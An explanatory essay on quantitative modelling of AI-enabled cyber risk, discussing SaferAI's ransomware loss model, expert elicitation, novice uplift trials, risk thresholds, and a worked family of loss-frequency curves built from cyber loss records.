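In late 2025, the leading AI developers' safety frameworks mostly relied on testing what a model could do. If a model showed a dangerous ability, such as exploiting flaws in software, the developer had to add matching protections. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that these frameworks set thresholds for capabilities and not for risk. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a capability is a hazard. The risk also depends on how many people would misuse it, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do.

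Murray and his co-authors belong to SaferAI, one of several groups that have tried to estimate parts of this risk. They describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues, who used more than 12,000 real incidents to find the most expensive steps in a cyberattack, then measured how much AI reduces their cost. Righetti and Halstead estimated how much a hypothetical test result, such as AI helping more students complete a dangerous laboratory task, should raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe. Neither approach gives a risk curve, because the first gives a cost and the second a change in probability.

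### Likelihood and severity in bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) stays close to Kaplan and Garrick's list of triplets. Assessors search for hazards systematically, then trace chains of cause and effect forward from each hazard and backward from each harm. A workbook guides them and records their reasoning. As Murray and colleagues explain, the suggested formula for likelihood is:

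P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

For example, if these are 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, the scenario has a probability of 0.001. The assessor assigns this probability to a broad likelihood band and the harm to a severity band, which can range from marginal to globally catastrophic, then uses the two bands to look up one of ten risk levels.

The bands discourage readers from taking the numbers too literally, but each scenario still gets a single rating. If an assessor knows each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, their product could be anywhere in a thousandfold range. To draw a family of curves from these ratings, the assessor would have to assign a probability to each band that each scenario might belong in, and say which scenarios share errors.

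### SaferAI's ransomware model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They favoured attacks that were already common, were realistic and seemed likely to benefit from AI. Entirely new kinds of attack are outside the models. Each model has the same form:

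average yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

They published the full details for one scenario, in which criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized firms, steal data, encrypt the firm's files and demand a ransom. Without AI, the inputs are:

| Input | 5th percentile | Best guess | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
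| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

(The ransom figure is an average that includes the roughly 70% of victims who pay nothing.)

An attempt succeeds only if all nine steps work, and multiplying the best guesses for each step gives a 6.4% chance of success. If 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes a loss of about $0.8 million, the expected yearly loss is about $102 million.

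Some of these inputs depend on long chains of judgement. The figure of 10 groups starts from an estimate of 700 affiliates, the individuals and gangs who rent ransomware from its developers. Murray and colleagues multiplied this by rough estimates of the share that are groups of the right size, attack firms of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws. They estimated attempts per year in three ways, getting 150 from the time each attack takes, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay motivated, and settled on 200.

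### Human and simulated experts

To estimate what AI adds, the SaferAI team used two sets of test problems for AI models, Cybench (40 tasks from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). For a given task, an expert assumes that attackers have an AI model able to solve it and every easier one, then estimates each input to the risk model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, had tried this with one set of tasks and one input.

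The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each input and task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and made a second set of estimates. The NUREG-1150 panels had also shared evidence before giving separate judgements. With ten inputs and five tasks per input, one scenario required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

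This took so long that the human experts covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the others, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also estimated a much larger increase in total losses from AI, in some cases over ten times the increase the simulated experts estimated.

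In the models, the best AI of October 2025 would reduce losses from ransomware attacks on large firms and from state espionage, two of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. Narrower ranges lower the mean, just as wider ones raised it at Zion. If the 95th percentile of a log-normal distribution falls from ten times the median to three times, the mean falls by about half. Part of the apparent reduction in losses may therefore come from overconfident estimates.

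### A distribution over an average

A computer then draws one expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's distributions, and multiplies them. Repeating this 100,000 times with the simulated experts gave these yearly losses for the small-firm ransomware scenario:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
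| A model that solves even the hardest test tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million in this table is the peak of a skewed distribution, while the $102 million calculated earlier is a product of best guesses, so we can't conclude from their similarity that AI made no difference. Murray and colleagues used means for the comparison with and without AI.

Each of the simulation's 100,000 results is an average yearly loss, and their spread represents only the experts' uncertainty about that average. The output is therefore more informative than a point estimate, but it isn't a family of risk curves. In their methods paper, Murray and colleagues write that all the randomness in the simulation is epistemic. They considered a two-level simulation that would also have included chance variation, but decided against it to keep the first version simple.

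An average yearly loss is the area under a risk curve, so SaferAI's output is a distribution of possible areas without the shapes of the curves. In the baseline, the 10 groups carry out about 128 successful attacks a year. If these attacks are independent and each cost the same, chance alone would rarely move the yearly loss more than about 20% from its average, so the average is a good summary. An attack on an electricity grid that happened once in 50 years and cost $5.1 billion would have the same average loss of $102 million a year, but there would be no loss in 98% of years. SaferAI's output could be identical for the two cases, although an insurer would need far more capital for the second.

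According to the abstract of the methods paper, the approach can support claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". Strictly, it supports claims about the long-run average. The 95th percentile of $1.75 billion means that the simulated experts give a 5% probability to an average above that amount, which is different from a 5% chance of losing that much next year. The teams acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of a given loss in a single year, and that rare, very large losses should have their own model. The next section builds a family of curves that can provide the single-year chance.

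### Using a measured effect

Murray and colleagues would rather use trials that measure how much AI helps people than ask experts to infer it from test scores. But such trials are expensive and cover only the AI models that exist at the time.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in a physical laboratory with 153 novices, 77 with AI and 76 without. The two groups had similarly little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30 on a scale covering skills such as pipetting and growing cells. Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. With so few completions, a standard calculation gives a range of possible effects, from AI cutting the completion rate to about a fifth to nearly tripling it.

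After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled the results for individual tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is a better input for a risk model than the completion rate because it uses more of the data, but choosing an analysis afterwards gives researchers more freedom to find an effect.

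Suppose novices cause some harm once in 1,000 years without AI, and that AI affects their success at only one step. Whether a particular novice succeeds is partly chance, which belongs inside each risk curve. The multiplier is a fixed but unknown number, so each possible value gives a different curve:

| Multiplier | Place in the distribution | Frequency of harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 2.5th percentile | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
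| 1.4 | Median | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 2.62 | 97.5th percentile | 2.6 × 10⁻³ |

A log-normal distribution fits these three numbers well. It has a mean of about 1.5 and implies a 15% chance that AI makes success less likely. On logarithmic axes, the multiplier moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. An analyst who thinks AI would also make each attack more harmful needs a second uncertain quantity, which the trial did not measure.

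If harm requires three such steps, the analyst has to decide whether the multiplier is the same at each. If it is, the interval for the whole sequence runs from 0.74³ to 2.62³, or about 0.4 to 18, and the mean is 4.3. If the three multipliers are independent, the mean is 3.2. The same problem arises with two generators that share an unknown failure rate.

Novices gained much more from AI in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used only computer-based tasks. Their accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. The headline result, that they were 4.16 times more accurate (with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the ratio divides the odds with AI by the odds without it. An analyst who multiplied a step's 30% success rate by 4.16 would get an impossible 125%.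 Correctly multiplying the odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of 64%.

The laboratory trial is better evidence about physical work, while the computer tasks are better evidence about planning and analysis. Neither interval accounts for the difference between volunteers and determined criminals, or for newer AI models. An analyst estimating risk in late 2026 should therefore use a wider distribution than the trial's, probably centered on a higher value, but the trial doesn't show how much higher.

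### Numerical risk thresholds

Murray and colleagues want developers and regulators to set limits on risk itself. They cite the American aviation regulator's rule that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. This rule combines a frequency with a severity, like a single point on an acceptance line. For AI, they suggest thresholds for expected harm. A regulator could then act on a finding, for example, that a model's expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year, with 90% confidence.

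To apply such a threshold, an analyst first has to estimate each modelled scenario's share of it. Suppose the limit for all AI-enabled cybercrime is $1 billion a year, and the analyst estimates that ransomware attacks on small firms cause a tenth of the losses. That scenario's share would be $100 million, but if the attacks actually cause only a twentieth of the losses, it should be $50 million. The analyst then works out which protections would keep the scenario's risk below its share and checks whether they are effective enough.

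It also matters whether the limit applies to all losses or only those AI adds. The ransomware model's baseline of $102 million, which assumes criminals have no useful AI, exceeds a $100 million limit on total losses. A limit on the increase makes more sense for deciding whether to release an AI model. To get the distribution of the increase, the analyst has to subtract losses without AI from losses with AI within each simulated sample, using the same assumptions about crime in both cases. Subtracting the percentiles of the two loss distributions doesn't give the same result.

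The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers four kinds of "systemic" risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Murray and colleagues designed their method for all four, and cite the code as emphasizing systematic risk modelling. But they have mainly tested it on cyberattacks, for which there is far more data than for the other three.

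A limit on expected harm would avoid the inconsistencies that Evans and Verlander found in acceptance lines, because expected harms from different sources can be added together. But under such a limit, the 128 ransomware attacks a year and the rare attack on the grid would be equally acceptable unless the regulator gave disasters extra weight.

### The dispute over false precision

Supporters of quantification think numbers make disagreements easier to find and settle, and are much easier to check or improve than a phrase like "a significant increase in risk". Someone who doubts the $102 million estimate can say whether the mistake is in the number of gangs, the success rate or the damage. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* also argues that a shared risk model lets researchers build on each other's tests.

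Quantitative estimates can also be checked against outside data. The ransomware model implies about $20 million a year in ransoms for the 100 or so criminals it covers. Scaling up to an estimated 3,000 ransomware criminals gives $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024, according to the analytics firm Chainalysis. The check isn't fully independent, because the model also uses Chainalysis data, but it would have exposed a tenfold error in the ransom estimates.

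The objection to these models is that many of their numbers look like measurements but are guesses. Criminals do not publish their failures, and firms often hide attacks. One source that Murray and colleagues consulted reported 493 million ransomware attempts in a year, which would mean about 160,000 for each criminal. Nobody has data linking a score on a hacking test to real losses, so even experts who agree could all be wrong. During the study, one expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

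The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, with no safeguards, and that defenders don't respond with AI of their own. Both assumptions raise the estimated losses. The models also leave out novel attacks and don't treat extreme losses separately, which lowers the estimates. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, and calculating a percentile to three digits doesn't account for them.

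The SaferAI team accepts much of this criticism. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and recommend using the models to compare options, such as which defences to improve first. The Lewis committee similarly endorsed the method of the *Reactor Safety Study* but distrusted its numbers. However, comparisons can also be wrong if a model treats two scenarios differently, as the narrow ranges from the simulated experts show.

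Murray and colleagues' best answer to the charge of false precision is that others can test the predictions. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers have to review it. But such tests work only for large effects. A survey of firms found that the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another. With changes that large, a 40% increase due to AI could go unnoticed for years. For catastrophes that have never happened, even a tenfold increase in frequency might not show up in the record.

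## A worked family of risk curves for AI-enabled cyber losses

A family of risk curves shows an insurer how likely a very large loss is next year, which an average yearly loss does not. The inputs in this example are invented except where a source is named. Murray and colleagues calculated losses from numbers of attackers, attempts and successes. This example starts instead from a count of past losses, which makes it easier to replace the invented numbers with real ones.

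### Fixing the question

The curves in this example count cyber events worldwide that cost at least $100 million during 2027. Attackers and defenders have the AI models that were publicly available on 1 October 2026, and nothing better. Losses with a common cause count as one event.

The curves include events in which nobody used AI, because investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used it. AI's contribution is the difference between these curves and the ones for a world without useful AI.

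Suppose 12 such events happened in the six years before AI had any effect:

| Scenario | Events in six years |
|---|---|
| Criminals extort money from a large organization | 5 |
| An attack or fault at a shared supplier disrupts its customers | 3 |
| A state destroys data or disrupts services | 2 |
| Criminals steal money or cryptocurrency | 2 |
| Other | 0 |

The Jeffreys prior, used earlier for unlisted reactor accidents, adds half an event to a count. Applying it to the total gives a mean of 12.5/6, or 2.08 events a year. Applying it to each of the five rows separately adds half an event five times and gives 14.5/6, or 2.42. Splitting events into more categories should not raise the estimated total rate, so the analyst should estimate the total first and then divide it among the rows. "Other" still gets a small share, although its count is zero.

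### Three uncertain inputs

The full distribution for the baseline frequency λ is a gamma distribution:

p(λ | 12 events in 6 years) ∝ λ^11.5 e^(−6λ)

Its 90% range is 1.2 to 3.1 events a year.

The second input is the AI effect, M, which multiplies the baseline frequency. Its median is 1.5 and its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.8. A log-normal distribution fitted to these numbers has a mean of 1.61 and gives a 14% chance that AI makes large losses less frequent, for example by helping defenders more than attackers.

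The third input is how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent α, losses ten times as large are 10^α times as rare. The analyst gives probability 0.25 to an exponent of 0.8, 0.5 to 1.1 and 0.25 to 1.5, so a tenfold larger loss is about 6, 13 or 32 times as rare. A lower exponent means a heavier tail, with more very large losses.

Each combination of the three inputs gives a complete risk curve. The frequency of losses of at least x is:

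F(x) = λ M (x / $100 million)^(−α)

With the mean baseline and the median AI effect, the three exponents give these yearly frequencies:

| Loss of at least | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1.1 | Exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| $1 billion | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| $10 billion | 0.079 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| $100 billion | 0.012 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 |

At $10 billion, moving from the lightest tail to the heaviest multiplies the frequency by 25. Moving from the bottom to the top of the AI effect's 90% range multiplies it by only 3.5, and doing the same for the baseline multiplies it by 2.6.

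That comparison is slightly unfair, because the two outer exponents together have half the probability, while only a tenth of the probability lies outside a 90% range. A fairer measure is each input's share of the variance in the logarithm of the frequency. At $100 million, the AI effect accounts for 64% of the variance and the baseline for the rest. The exponent accounts for 59% at $1 billion and 85% at $10 billion, where the AI effect accounts for only 9%. Better evidence about the AI effect would therefore do little to reduce the uncertainty about how often $10 billion losses will happen.

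### The family and the chance of a loss next year

An analyst who draws thousands of combinations of the three inputs, treating them as independent, gets the following summary. All columns except the last give frequencies per year:

| Loss of at least | Mean without AI | Mean with AI | 5th percentile with AI | Median with AI | 95th percentile with AI | Chance of at least one in 2027, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
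| $100 million | 2.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 92% |
| $1 billion | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.7 | 24% |
| $10 billion | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.11 | 3.1% |
| $100 billion | 0.0026 | 0.0042 | 0.00006 | 0.0015 | 0.018 | 0.4% |

The last column is the average of the chances under each curve. At $1 billion, treating the mean frequency of 0.29 as known would give 25% instead of 24%, so using the full family of curves makes little difference for a single year.

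As at Surry, the percentile columns follow different curves at different loss sizes. At $100 million, the 95th percentile depends on curves with a high event frequency, but at $10 billion it depends almost entirely on curves with a heavy tail.

As with the ransomware losses, each draw should use the same baseline and exponent for the worlds with and without AI. The ratio between the two curves is then the AI effect, and the chance that AI lowers the frequency is 14% at every size of loss. If the analyst drew separate inputs for each world, many draws would combine a light tail in the world with AI and a heavy tail in the world without it. At $10 billion, AI would then appear to lower the frequency in about 39% of draws, almost entirely because the inputs were drawn separately.

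### When the average loss is infinite

If the exponent is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, because the extra size of very large losses outweighs their rarity. No real loss is infinite, but a long record would have no stable average, since each new record loss could pull it up again. The analyst can set a maximum loss, and this makes the average finite. With the mean baseline and the median AI effect, the expected loss per year is:

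| Largest possible loss | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1.1 | Exponent 1.5 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $5.0 billion | $1.9 billion | $0.92 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $8.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $0.93 billion | $3.5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $14.4 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.94 billion | $5.1 billion |
| No limit | Infinite | $3.4 billion | $0.94 billion | Infinite |

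If the exponent of 0.8 has any probability, even 1%, the overall average is infinite unless losses are capped. The choice of cap then affects the answer more than the AI effect's median does. The largest loss recorded in Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2022* (2022) was $12 billion, but setting the cap there would assume that no future loss will be larger. This dependence on the cap is a problem for the proposal to regulate AI by limiting expected harm, because two analysts with the same data could disagree about compliance just by choosing different caps. They would still agree about the frequency of losses below both caps.

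### What loss records say about the tail

Several studies suggest that an exponent below 1 is realistic. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) reports estimates mostly below 0.5, based on Advisen's commercial database for 2008 to 2020. But only 3,792 of the 132,126 events had the loss and company data the study needed, and firms that publish their losses may not be typical.

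Another reason for caution about the estimates below 0.5 is that Malavasi and colleagues fitted the distribution for each type of event to losses above a threshold of $200,000 or less. Most of the data therefore came from losses hundreds of times smaller than the ones at issue here, and a curve that fits those well can have the wrong slope above $100 million.

The research firm Cyentia Institute used the same database in *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) but concluded that the losses neatly fit a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite mean. Its *IRIS 2025* (2025) gives a median loss of about $600,000 for 2015 to 2024 and a 95th percentile of $32 million. Under a log-normal distribution with those values, about 6% of losses over $100 million exceed $1 billion, and 0.17% exceed $10 billion. The first figure falls between the results for exponents of 1.1 and 1.5, and the second is close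 to the result for 1.5. Two reasonable analyses of the same database therefore give results near opposite ends of the family.

The most direct evidence comes from the largest events. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) compared 24 cyber catastrophes from a 30-year period, each costing at least $1 billion, with smaller events taken from insurance claims. They used the number of victims as a stand-in for the loss. They found a power law plausible, with events five to seven times as rare for each tenfold increase in size. The exponent is therefore 0.70 to 0.85, which favours the heaviest of the three tails.

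Their extrapolation puts an event costing $100 billion to $250 billion at about once in 206 years. Extending the same slope from 24 events in 30 years would put a loss of at least $100 billion at once in 31 to 61 years. The estimated frequency therefore depends heavily on where the line starts, even with the same slope.

### Replacing the invented count

*IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* also counts 103 actual extreme events from 2015 to 2019, before modern AI. Of these, 28% cost more than $100 million and five cost at least $1 billion. Cyentia found loss estimates for only 74 of the events, so the 28% could be about 21 of those 74 or about 29 of all 103. The higher number seems more likely, because Cyentia reports the five largest as 5% of the total, which fits 103 events better than 74.

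With the Jeffreys prior, these counts give a rate of 4.3 or 5.9 events a year, two to three times the invented baseline. The five losses over $1 billion also change the weights on the exponents. With an exponent of 0.8, about 16% of losses over $100 million would exceed $1 billion, compared with 3% for an exponent of 1.5. Applying Bayes' theorem raises the probability of the 0.8 exponent from 25% to 79% if there were 21 events, or to 64% if there were 29. The probability of the 1.5 exponent falls below 1% in both cases.

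| Loss of at least | Invented inputs, without AI | 21 events in five years | 29 events in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 per year | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| $1 billion | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| $10 billion | 0.020 | 0.091 | 0.11 |

The real counts raise the mean frequency at $10 billion about fivefold, far more than the median AI effect does. At $1 billion, they give a frequency close to the 0.8 a year in Henderson and colleagues' list. This agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because Cyentia counted each affected company separately, while a catastrophe in the other list can include many companies. Public records may also be biased towards a heavy tail, since a company can hide a $100 million loss more easily than a $1 billion one.

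British data show how much the definition of an event matters. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which the insurance industry set up, considers events that could cost more than £100 million and that affect several organizations, according to SC Magazine UK's *Cyber Events Now Assessed on Severity*. It treated the 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op as one event because they shared their timing, attackers and methods, according to Security Affairs' *The financial impact of Marks & Spencer and Co-op cyberattacks could reach £440M*. Computer Weekly puts their combined cost at £270 million to £440 million. The Centre left out an attack on Harrods because too little was known about it.

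The other event was the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Wells (2025) reports the Centre's estimate of £1.9 billion in losses, with more than 5,000 organizations disrupted. RUSI's *Cyber Monitoring Centre* confirms that the Centre completed two assessments in 2025. A count of two in one year gives a mean of 2.5 a year for Britain alone, with a 90% range of 0.6 to 5.5. One carefully assessed year is weak evidence of the long-run frequency, especially one that included the costliest cyber incident in British history. But it still adds to the evidence that two events a year is too low for the whole world.

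### Past years are not like next year

A gamma distribution for next year's frequency makes sense only if the analyst judges next year exchangeable with past years, the condition for de Finetti's theorem. Cyber losses did not meet this condition even before AI became a significant factor. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2022) corrected a count of cyber events for late reporting and found that its trend changed six times between 2011 and 2020. Growth sped up after the first two changes, in November 2011 and October 2015. The count then declined after February 2017 and began growing again after September 2018.

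Late reporting seriously distorts counts of recent events. In the Advisen data, an average of 182 days passed between an event and its discovery or first notice, and another 836 days before the event entered the database. An analyst who counted last year's events today would miss many of them and might conclude that AI had reduced the risk. When Cyentia Institute checked an apparent fall in incidents at the end of 2024 against a source that reports faster, it found no fall.

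AI makes the problem worse because its abilities change within months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that its estimate of this length's doubling time had fallen from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Task length grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9 at the later one. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

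These figures do not translate directly into losses. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Its simulated company networks are small and have no active defences, and the simulated attack begins after the attacker has got in. Nobody has measured how much a doubling of task length raises the frequency of large losses. If each doubling raised it by 10%, the frequency would be 28% higher by the end of the year at the faster rate. If each doubling raised it by 30%, the frequency would almost double.

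The question in this example avoids some of this difficulty by assuming that no better models appear. Even so, a model's abilities can change while its name stays the same. A newer version of Mythos Preview, for example, completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A real forecast for 2027 would also have to allow for models released during the year.

One simple allowance is to double the spread of the AI effect on a logarithmic scale. The median stays at 1.5, but the 90% range widens to about 0.4 to 5.3 and the mean rises from 1.6 to 2.0, which raises the mean curve by about a quarter. Uncertainty about the tail exponent still accounts for two thirds of the variance at $10 billion.

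### Attackers and defenders adapt

A single multiplier raises the whole curve by the same proportion, but recent insurance data suggest that frequency and severity can move in opposite directions. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2025, claims from the largest American clients of the insurer Chubb fell from about 15 to 10 per 100 policies, while the average cost of a claim doubled from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million. Claim costs per policy therefore rose by about a third.

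If AI doubled every loss without changing the number of attacks, the frequency of losses above any fixed size would rise by a factor of 2^α, which is 1.7 when α is 0.8 and 2.8 when α is 1.5. The factor would then vary across the family of curves, so the analyst could not treat M and α as independent.

Defences can also change the slope. In retail, Cyentia Institute found that the 90th percentile of losses fell from $147 million in 2008 to $6 million in 2024, and it suspects payment-card security rules and chip cards helped. The same percentile for intrusions into computer systems fell from $221 million to $7.4 million, while for ransomware it rose from $5 million to $28 million. Criminals moved to a more profitable kind of attack as defenders dealt with an older one. AI could have the same effect, with large companies using it to find their own weaknesses while smaller ones fall behind.

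Suppose AI doubles the frequency of losses over $100 million but halves the frequency of those over $10 billion. If the curve without AI has an exponent of 1.1, the curve with AI would have an exponent of 1.4, and the two would cross at $1 billion. Whether AI had made things worse would depend on the size of loss one cared about.

The AI effect can also change during the year. If attackers learn to use a new model first, the effect might be 2.8 for four months and then 0.8 for the remaining eight, once defenders catch up. The average over the year is about 1.5, but an analyst who extrapolated from the first four months would use 2.8, almost twice as much.

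The evidence on whether the tail is getting heavier is mixed. Eling and colleagues found that the tail had become lighter over time for financial losses but heavier for the number of stolen records. SiliconANGLE's *Dataminr warns cyber 'mega-loss' era has arrived* (2026) reports a heavier tail for financial losses in 2025, with clusters of losses around $100 million and above $1 billion. Dataminr sells threat monitoring, and one year is a short record for such rare events, so the claim justifies keeping a wide range of exponents but not moving all the weight to the lowest.

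### One cause, many victims

The NotPetya malware caused 9 of the 12 extreme losses that Cyentia recorded in one quarter in mid-2017. An analyst who treated these losses as independent would overstate the evidence for both the baseline and the exponent. The invented count could have the same problem. If its 12 events came from four causes with three victims each, the 90% range for the baseline would widen from 1.2–3.1 losses a year to 0.8–4.2.

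Dependence also changes the shape of each curve. If an average of 3.1 companies a year each lose $200 million, and each loss has a separate cause, no event costs more than $200 million. If half of the victims instead come from attacks that hit 50 companies at once, the average number of victims and yearly loss stay the same, but the frequency of events over $100 million falls from 3.1 to 1.6 a year. The frequency of events costing $10 billion rises from zero to 0.031 a year, which is about the mean for the whole illustrative family.

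Shared software already causes losses like this. Recamara reports in *Top 10 cyber incidents in 2024* that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million devices and cost $5.4 billion. The Cyber Monitoring Centre calls this kind of event "shallow and broad" because it affects many businesses but does limited damage to each. According to CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*, the Centre had not yet seen an event in Britain both deep and broad enough for the top two of its five categories.

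Trusted connections between companies can spread a loss too. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021), insiders or outside suppliers contributed to 34 of the 50 largest incidents with multiple victims, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses.

AI adds a new shared cause of loss if many businesses depend on the same few models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) contrasts this with hurricanes and pandemics, which start outside the insured businesses and whose intensity insurers can measure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges the risk of such accumulated losses low or manageable for now, partly because insurers can exclude them from policies, but expects that to change quickly. An exclusion leaves the loss with the victims, so it would not lower a risk curve for society as a whole.

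Attackers may also use the same AI model. A new ability in a widely used model could help many criminal groups in the same week, and the provider could stop them all at once by blocking it. Large events would then come in bursts, and a quiet year would be weaker evidence of safety than it is under the gamma distribution.

Some of these events may have no precedent, and multiplying a past frequency cannot account for them. Suppose the analyst adds new kinds of event at a rate of 0.05 a year. If their sizes follow the existing distribution, the mean frequency of losses of at least $10 billion hardly changes. If they all cost at least $10 billion, it rises from 0.033 to 0.083 a year.

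### Observations that would narrow the family

Counting large losses is a slow way to measure AI's effect on how often they occur. Suppose the baseline were known to be exactly 2.08 large losses a year, and AI had raised that rate by half. It would take about 13 years, on average, for the count to favour a 50% increase over no effect by 20 to 1, and the AI models would have changed many times by then.

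Smaller losses would give an answer sooner. If they were a hundred times as common, equally strong evidence would take about seven weeks to accumulate, though reporting delays would add much more time. The analyst would also have to assume that AI affects small and large losses equally, which the Chubb figures make doubtful. AI's effect would still have to be separated from other changes over the same period. Comparing similar companies that face attackers with and without AI would help, but investigators would need to record which attackers used it.

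Near misses are another source of data. CyberCube's *Economy Shows Resilience to Recent Cyber Attacks* counts more than 100 events with catastrophic potential in six years, nearly all of which cost insurers little. CyberCube sells risk models, so it has an interest in finding such events, but even a rough list would give about 17 observations a year. If defenders started taking longer to contain these events, an analyst would have reason to raise the far end of the curve before a catastrophe happened.

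The tail is easier to study with existing records. If exact loss sizes are known, distinguishing an exponent of 0.8 from 1.5 takes an average of about 12 independent losses over $100 million, and distinguishing 0.8 from 1.1 takes about 53. *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* lists enough large events for the first comparison, and finding loss estimates for the 29 events that lack them would help with the second.

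The most useful data on dependence would be how many companies rely on each AI provider and how long they could operate without it. A regulator could collect both before a provider fails. AISI is also adding active defences to its simulated networks. The results should show whether the rapid growth in task length continues against those defences, which would help analysts decide how much to widen the range for the AI effect for next year's models.
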